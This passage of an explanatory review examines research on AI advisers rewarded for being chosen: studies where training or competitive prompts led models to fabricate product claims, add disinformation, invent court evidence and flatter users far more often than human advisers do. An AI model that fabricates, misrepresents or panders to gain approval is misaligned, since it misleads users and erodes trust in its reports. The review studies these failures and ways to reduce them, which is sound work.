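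One of El and Zou's charts shows harm rising in nine of ten cases, where each case is one model and one kind of harm, with the two training methods combined. When the methods are counted separately, harm rose in 18 of 20 cases. But the result depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the personas only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, harm rose in only 13 of 20 cases, even though text feedback produced more wins on average.

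### How much the false claims helped

El and Zou checked whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. They showed 38 people pairs of sales texts for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one written after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is close to its win rate with the simulated audience.

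False claims can't explain much of this preference. GPT-4o detected misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The same is true of Qwen's social media posts. Training added disinformation to about 3.1% of them. Even if all of those posts won, and only half would have won without the disinformation, this would account for only about 1.6 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained.

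Harm also rose where training barely helped the models win. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen won 50.1% of its sales contests, but the number of its pitches that contained misrepresentations rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15. El and Zou's abstract makes the link between winning and harm look stronger than it was. It pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama after text feedback.

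El and Zou did not train a control model on randomly picked messages, so their results don't show how much of the harm came from fine-tuning itself. Their tests for harm were also crude. "Disinformation" meant any number missing from the source, so an invented quotation would not have counted. Populist language counted as harm even if the statement was true. When people labeled 20 examples for each test, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 16 to 18.

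The simulated audience also could not check what was true, much like a rater who looks nothing up. El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to punish a fabrication.

### Telling models to win a sale

Instructions alone can produce much higher rates of fabrication than this training did. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used AI models as merchants in a simulated marketplace built from the catalogs of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then wrote a listing. The researchers checked every claim the merchant added against the full product record. The fabrication rate is the share of added claims that the record didn't support.

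The researchers told the merchants that the more attractive listing would win the sale, and that they should list only attributes their product really had. The four models, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%.

Yang and colleagues then tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, from a polite request to a checklist. When the prompt stressed beating competitors, fabrication rates ranged from 43% to 93% with these instructions and from 82% to 99% without any. Only one wording made a large difference, a warning that buyers would complain and the merchant's reputation would fall. It cut the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but the rate was still 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

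These rates partly reflect how the models resolved contradictory instructions. One version of the prompt made beating competitors their "ONLY objective", and another included the instruction "Ignore generic disclaimers". A chatbot trained on users' choices faces a different pressure, since nobody has told it to disregard honesty. Head-to-head competition also mattered, since fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product differed from its rivals'.

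When the same four models acted as shoppers and had to choose between an honest listing and one with a single made-up feature added, Gemma picked the padded listing 80% of the time and the others did so almost every time. Unlike the user in Hörner and Onuchic's model, the shoppers had no independent evidence about the products. They were instructed to judge value by price and listed attributes, so extra features made a listing look better.

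### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace that can't check claims can still count complaints. Yang and colleagues use them to set each merchant's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1 and affects how many buyers it gets. The difficulty is that some satisfied buyers complain by mistake and some misled buyers never complain:

complaint rate = (share of buyers misled × their chance of complaining) + (share satisfied × their chance of complaining)

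After each round, the merchant's reputation recovers a little and then falls by

c × (1 + λ × reputation) × max(0, complaint rate − τ)

In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the threshold τ is 7.5%, so an honest merchant normally loses nothing. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The factor with λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, because buyers scrutinize their claims less and so complain less often. With λ at 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero for the same excess of complaints.

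Suppose a merchant with a reputation of zero misleads 20% of its buyers and half of those complain. Its complaint rate is 14%, well above the threshold. If buyers misled by a top-rated merchant are 4.6 times less likely to complain, a top-rated merchant that misleads the same share of buyers has a complaint rate of only about 6%. That is below the threshold, so it incurs no penalty, however large λ is. The rule therefore works only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. Yang and colleagues calculate that a merchant that exploited the threshold perfectly would cause little harm in their main setting, and that the rule would fail only as the two complaint rates came close together.

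The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell only when the software also followed a drop in reputation with a note telling the merchant that its last change was hurting it and that it should reverse that change. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, to 16% and 20%, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. A neutral note of the same length, given at the same times, had almost no effect.

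Yang and colleagues conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest, since the note never mentions honesty and merchants that were not penalized never received it. But unlike the neutral note, this one included an instruction to undo their last change, and the models may simply have followed it. The models were also only told about their sales, not trained on them. If a developer used the penalty as a training reward, it could change a model's behavior without any note.

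Buyers can benefit even if a dishonest merchant never reforms, because its low reputation reduces its sales. Yang and colleagues measured welfare by adding the share of buyers who were misled to the share of sales that honest merchants lost through mistaken complaints, so a lower total is better. Their rule did better than five other penalty rules for all four models. Honest merchants kept all their sales under it, compared with 89% without the threshold. These comparisons all used merchants that received the note, so they don't show how much the penalty alone would improve welfare.

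Complaints can reveal bad advice, but only when users can see that it failed. A homeowner will notice if her cellar is still damp after a repair, but personal advice rarely gets such a clear test.

### What theory predicts for an adviser with a known bias

The merchants wanted only to be picked, but an adviser may also care what the user does with its advice, as the biased builder does in the repair example. Crawford and Sobel's model shows how much such an adviser can credibly say if it can't commit to a rule and the user knows its bias.

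Suppose again that every cost from $1,000 to $3,000 is equally likely. The builder wants the homeowner to set aside $240 more than the true cost, so his bias, b, is 0.12 on a scale where $1,000 is 0 and $3,000 is 1. If she believed every quote, he would add $240, and if she learned to subtract $240, he would add $480. Exact quotes therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

A vague statement can be believable. Suppose the builder says only whether the cost is above or below $1,520. She sets aside the middle of the range he names, which is $1,260 if he says below and $2,260 if he says above. If the true cost is exactly $1,520, he would like her to set aside $1,760, which is halfway between those amounts, so he doesn't mind which answer he gives. If the cost is lower, he prefers the lower answer, and if it is higher, he prefers the higher one, so he has no reason to lie.

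The same reasoning at each boundary makes every range longer than the one below it by 4b. For N ranges to fit between 0 and 1, the shortest must have a positive length, which requires

2b × N × (N − 1) < 1

A bias of $20 allows up to seven ranges, and a bias of $240 only two.

### What models told about their bias do

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role. In each prompt, they told the model the truth, the bias and the payoffs, and asked it for one short message. They used five levels of bias and 200 values of the truth. In some prompts they asked the model to maximize its payoff, in some they stressed honesty, and in others they did neither.

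The models mostly reported the truth plus their bias. Told that the repair would cost $2,000 and that they wanted her to set aside $240 too much, they would typically say $2,240. At the smallest positive bias, 99.5% of the numbers they gave were within 0.002 of this rule. Stressing honesty instead of payoff made a negligible difference. (These results exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often ignored the required format.)

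A user who knows the bias can undo this kind of shading. If she hears $2,240, she subtracts $240 and sets aside $2,000, as she would have after an honest report, so the adviser gains nothing. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much of the possible information about the truth the messages carried. At the largest bias it was 82%, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium.

If the user takes quotes at face value, however, the adviser's best strategy is to add the bias, because the user then sets aside exactly the amount that most benefits the adviser. The experiment assumed a reader who had learned from many messages how to interpret them, but real users may know less. If the homeowner knew only that the bias was between $0 and $240, with every amount equally likely, she could subtract $120 and would still typically be off by about $70.

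Some of the models could produce the vague messages that theory predicts. When the prompt said how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. But vagueness usually made the adviser worse off against this reader. In the two-range example, the amount the homeowner sets aside typically misses the builder's target by about $445, compared with $240 if the builder reveals the truth. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show what models would do when vagueness would help the adviser.

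Pandering differs from a fixed bias because its direction depends on what the user already believes. A homeowner who knew how strongly an adviser pandered could still correct for it, as long as the adviser's estimate varied with the true cost. But if she expected a $1,000 bill and the adviser repeated that figure whatever the true cost was, she could not work out the true cost from its answer.

### When the model knows what its listener believes

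All three studies show models slanting their reports, but none tests whether models slant them toward what a user already believes. El and Zou's models wrote each message for all 20 personas and learned from the majority's choice, so they couldn't tailor it to one listener's beliefs. Yang and colleagues' shoppers wanted more features, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the user no opinion.

No published experiment appears to have measured users' prior beliefs and then made AI advisers compete to be chosen by those users. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, come closest, although they measured the advisers' opinions rather than the users'. They asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge who was likely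 to disagree with it, told it to persuade that judge, and let it choose which side to defend.

The models often switched to the judge's side when the prompt described the judge but rarely switched when it didn't, so the judge's presumed beliefs caused most of the switching. Competition had no consistent effect. The two OpenAI models switched more often when they faced an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often without one.

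Everyone expects a debater to argue a case, so choosing a side in a debate differs from misreporting a best estimate. The questions also had no correct answers. The judge model never adopted the beliefs in the description, so the experiment can't show whether switching sides would have persuaded a judge who held them. With this neutral judge, models were more persuasive when they defended their original view.

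Rewarding a model for changing someone's mind pushes it to challenge their beliefs rather than pander to them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade an AI juror, and its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Some jurors started at 50% and others at 10%.

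When facing the skeptical juror, the prosecutors made up about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six after it. Prosecutors trained against the skeptical juror fabricated evidence in nearly every case, compared with 73% of cases for those trained against the neutral juror. Advisers rewarded for changing a user's belief can thus make more false claims when the user's prior belief conflicts with their goal. The prosecutors had no rival who might expose them, and they were not rewarded for agreeing with the juror.

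Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether the invented claims were true. Versions from later in training were worse at recognizing these fabrications, so some of the false evidence may have been error rather than deliberate deception. Training models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable ways to persuade, a few honest examples, and a penalty for misconduct.

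## Whether users choose the adviser that agrees with them, and what follows

Rewarding an adviser for being chosen pushes it toward agreement only if users tend to choose advisers that agree with them. People often say they want something other than agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey about what people expect from AI, in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In experiments where people talk to chatbots and then rate them, the results are less clear and depend heavily on what the agreeable chatbot is compared with.

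### How much more chatbots agree than people do

Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. Their main finding was that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

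The 49% figure is the gap, in percentage points, between how often the models and humans endorsed the user's action. According to Stanford (2026), it covers two sets of prompts, advice requests and Reddit posts. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the action in 39% of their answers and the models in about 87%, more than twice as often. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases and humans in none, because the researchers had picked posts that readers condemned. The 49% is roughly the average of these two gaps. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts.

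The percentages for advice requests count only answers that clearly took a side, and most did not. If we use figures in the preprint to count all the answers, the models explicitly endorsed the user 25% of the time and humans 12%, while the models explicitly disapproved 3% of the time and humans 19%. The models therefore differed from humans at least as much in disapproving less often as in endorsing more often.

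Reddit may also be a harsh standard. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, point out that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where users expect argument. They ran a closer comparison with 572 people. Some of the participants entered a lottery for £97 and had to decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, they discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT or another participant, or talked to nobody. ChatGPT affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The gap is therefore still large when the advisers are ordinary people in a private conversation.

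### What people prefer after trying both

People also prefer an agreeable chatbot, at least over one that takes the other side. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict in their own lives. Those who got the agreeable version rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They also trusted its competence and integrity more.

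The researchers compared the agreeable adviser with a harshly critical one, though, rather than an even-handed one. They told one version of GPT-4o to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable, and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second version condemned people who had behaved well along with those who hadn't, and still scored only about half a point lower. The agreeable version was closer to real products. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without these instructions, both models endorsed the participants about as often as the agreeable version did. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer something like an ordinary chatbot to one that always blames them.

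Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral alternative. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the one that affirmed their views. Nearly half preferred one of the other two, which drew about 25% and 20% of participants, judging by the paper's test statistic.

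Those who picked the agreeable chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem more like the users in Egorov and Sonin's model, who enjoy welcome news, than like the homeowner, who takes agreement as a sign of competence. Other results suggest that users do make the homeowner's mistake. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought the agreeable chatbot more capable, and about as many spontaneously called it objective (7%) as called the condemning one objective (8%).

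The same mistake is stronger in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the participant's view and others to question it. Participants tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, as Hedrih (2026) recounts in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Users who judge bias this way can't avoid a slanted adviser by choosing one that seems unbiased.

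### When the alternative is an ordinary chatbot

A developer deciding whether to make its chatbot more agreeable needs to compare the more agreeable version with its current one, which already agrees with users a good deal. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then, depending on the task, they talked to a baseline chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without talking to either. The more sycophantic chatbot's instructions differed only by one added sentence, which told it to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

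The baseline chatbot favored the participant's leaning in 62% of the considerations it raised, and the added sentence increased this to 77%. The change did not make the chatbot more popular. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, from an average of 65%. This last difference is borderline statistically significant, but the margin of error almost rules out an increase. Participants had some reason to answer carefully, because for 1% of them one of these choices decided which chatbot they talked to later.

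Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o made participants about 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again. So in this setting, a developer that wanted users to choose its chatbot would have done better to improve the model than to add flattery.

Naveed and Fain found something similar when they gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: a default with no special instructions, an "objective" persona that put accuracy and independent judgment ahead of agreement, and two sycophantic personas that favored agreement, one mildly and one strongly. The four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the objective persona ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60%, the mildly sycophantic persona 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

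The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one persona each. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.41 for the default and 3.76 for the objective persona, which people also found less respectful and less trustworthy. The sycophantic personas scored no higher than the default. After statistical adjustment, their satisfaction ratings were 0.12 to 0.17 points lower, a difference within the margin of error. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a modest gain. It also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so the results don't show anyone knowingly preferring a wrong answer.

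### Whether demand peaks near present levels

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. Their data put a rough upper limit on that amount, if satisfaction rises with agreement up to a peak and then falls at the same rate. Participants liked the chatbot slightly less when 77% of its considerations supported them than when 62% did, so the peak would be below about 70%, the midpoint between the two. It could be well below 62%, the baseline, since the experiment didn't test a less agreeable chatbot.

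Naveed and Fain's study did have one. On one of their benchmarks, the objective persona agreed with the user's stated view 55% of the time, the default 72% and the strongly sycophantic persona 90%. A parabola drawn through their three adjusted satisfaction ratings peaks at about 78% agreement, where satisfaction would be 0.05 points out of five higher than with the default. The ratings are too noisy to locate the peak exactly, but they fit a curve that climbs steeply from the objective persona to the default and then flattens.

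Agreement may not have caused that climb. The objective persona also had instructions to point out problems in the user's reasoning, and people may have disliked how it did so. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the effect of agreement. A chatbot that disagreed just as often but more gracefully might have scored as well as the default.

The models on the market look roughly as they would if developers had settled near a peak. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the added sentence. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. If the small upward drift in their data were real, models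 would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version with the added sentence.

These figures come from first replies, given under the experiment's instructions to have a friendly conversation, so they may not match what people see in each company's app. They also don't show that user demand set the level. Developers use similar training methods and data, which could produce similar models even if users wanted something else. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is another reason for caution, because people who tried that unusually flattering version before its release seemed to like it.

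If demand does peak near present levels of agreement, competition for users would keep agreement roughly where it is instead of driving it ever higher. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model gives the same result when readers share a belief, because every newspaper then prints the mixture of accuracy and agreement those readers like best. A developer could make its chatbot a little more critical and lose almost no users, because demand is nearly flat around its peak. It would lose many more by switching to something like the objective persona.

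An average peak can also hide large differences between people. Some participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment wanted to be challenged. A chatbot that adapts to each user could become more agreeable for those who like agreement and less agreeable for everyone else, and a test of its first replies to standard messages would show no change.

### What agreement does to decisions

Choosing an agreeable adviser is harmful only if it leads to worse judgments. Here the experiments seem to conflict.

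| Researchers | What people judged or decided | Alternative to the agreeable AI | Result with the agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Their own conduct in a real conflict | An AI that condemned them | 1.03 points surer of being in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends, on seven-point scales |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The other person's blame in a conflict | A neutral AI | No increase in blame |
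| Rathje and colleagues | Political issues | A chat about pets | More extreme and more certain views |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 tasks, most with real payoffs | No AI | Baseline: choices less polarized by 0.22 standard deviations. More sycophantic version: no significant change |
| Naveed and Fain | Three policy questions | The default or objective AI | No significant difference in how often opinions changed |
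| Maier and colleagues | How much of £97 to donate | A human adviser, or none | No significant difference in donations |

Much of the conflict comes from the differences in the third column. An AI that tells people they behaved badly should make them less sure of themselves, so the first result may be due as much to the condemnation as to the flattery. The study in the second row, of 1,099 people, supports this reading. Compared with a neutral AI, a single conversation with an agreeable one didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. However, this study measured different things from the first, so the two aren't fully comparable.

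Compared with a control group that talked about pets, validating chatbots in the political experiments made people's views more extreme, and questioning chatbots made them less extreme. But these chatbots had instructions to take a side, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

In the study, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart without AI. After talking to the baseline chatbot, each group moved about 0.11 standard deviations toward the other, which closed about a fifth of the gap. The chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, so people were not just drifting toward the middle. The estimated effect was less polarization in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only clear hint of more polarization came when people said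 how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, people's choices were about as polarized as they would have been without any AI. The extra flattery removed the benefit of advice but didn't leave them worse off than if they had asked nobody. They would have had trouble noticing the loss, because this version made them more certain of their decisions than the baseline did. An ordinary chatbot looked worse in the number-guessing experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, but there the AI could only supply further examples and couldn't raise a consideration that the person had overlooked.

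The subject of the advice may matter too, although Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others. But dividing three dollars with a stranger threatens a person's self-image less than asking whether she wronged her sister, and the researchers expect that agreement could do more harm in matters closer to people's identity. Their participants were less likely to want AI advice for moral tasks than for tasks with a correct answer, which would limit the harm. However, people do bring personal matters to chatbots, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice.

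In the donation experiment, people made a moral choice with real money. On average, they gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 after talking to no one. The differences could be due to chance, but AI advice could also have lowered donations by about £10 compared with no advice. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no effect as weak to moderate.

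They also found a plausible reason why the AI's advice changed so little. When they asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials, even when they cast it as an adviser. In live conversations it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It had already moved most of the way toward what the participants were inclined to do. This may not be pandering, because the right amount to give depends partly on the giver's values, which a good adviser takes into account. But it means that a model's answer to an isolated question can be a poor guide to what it will tell a user.

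An adviser that people like less doesn't necessarily help them more. In a second experiment, Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails and revise them after feedback from one of the four personas. Those who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words, compared with 9 for the default, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. In the policy discussions, people lost confidence in their opinion 14% of the time with the objective persona and 4% of the time with the default. That is an improvement only if they had been too confident, which is hard to judge because the policy questions had no correct answers.

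### Pleasant advice and misleading advice

People may like an adviser for one feature and have their judgment distorted by another. To separate the effects of validation and facts, Rathje and colleagues' third experiment used some chatbots that validated or disagreed with the participant without offering facts, and others that supplied facts for one side. Hedrih reports that the one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation was responsible for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

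Conlon and Schwardmann found similar evidence when they rated each conversation for flattery, agreement and the share of considerations that supported the user. The share of supporting considerations best predicted how much a chatbot polarized choices, and flattery predicted it least. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a warm, informal tone did not affect how much a reply changed people's judgments of their own conduct.

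This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that a chatbot could stay pleasant while giving both sides of the evidence. But the distinction has limits in personal conflicts, where the user is often asking whether she was right, and validating her tells her that she was.

Relying on users to correct for agreement looks less promising. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants read identical replies, but some were told a person had written them and others were told an AI had. Participants who believed the replies came from an AI trusted them less and rated them lower, yet the replies affected their judgments just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the same pattern for labels that warn about sycophancy. Warned users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations protected themselves much better, but these simulated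 users knew exactly how the chatbot chose its answers and applied Bayes' rule without error.

A warning that changes only what people think of a chatbot could still matter if it changed which one they used, because agreeing with users would then be less profitable for the developer. For that to happen, users would need a less agreeable chatbot to switch to and a way to recognize it.

### What ratings can't show about long-term use

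Almost all of this evidence comes from people who rated a chatbot minutes after first using it. Ibrahim and colleagues instead followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, assigning them to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

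The agreeable chatbot kept its appeal for all three weeks. People who used it found it more helpful than other participants found theirs, and felt better after talking to it. They felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as their close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. Satisfaction was only an exploratory measure, so this result needs repeating.

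About 16% of participants with a chatbot didn't finish all 12 sessions, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the three kinds. This is weak evidence that agreement doesn't keep users, because the researchers paid people to take part, with a bonus for finishing, and nobody could switch to another chatbot. Even participants who disliked their chatbot had good reason to continue.

A developer's gain from agreement depends on whether users stay, pay and come back, and small differences in how many do so add up. If 90% of one chatbot's subscribers renew each month and 91% of another's do, the two will have kept 28% and 32% of their original subscribers after a year. An experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss a one-point difference in monthly renewals. The 1.5-point drop that Conlon and Schwardmann measured is about that size, but it concerns which chatbot people wanted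 for another task in the same hour.

Users could also reverse their first impression of a chatbot over time. The theory predicts more honesty when users eventually learn whether the advice was right, and a subscriber has months to find out. None of these experiments let people discover that an agreeable chatbot had misled them and then switch to a rival. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants returned to the same chatbot 12 times, but on questions where people seldom learn the right answer.

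A better test would randomly assign existing subscribers to versions of a chatbot that differ only in how readily they agree. It would track renewals and switches to competing products for several months, and report separate results for questions whose answers users can later check. OpenAI already tests candidate versions on a small share of its users, so the large developers could run such a test. None appears to have published one.
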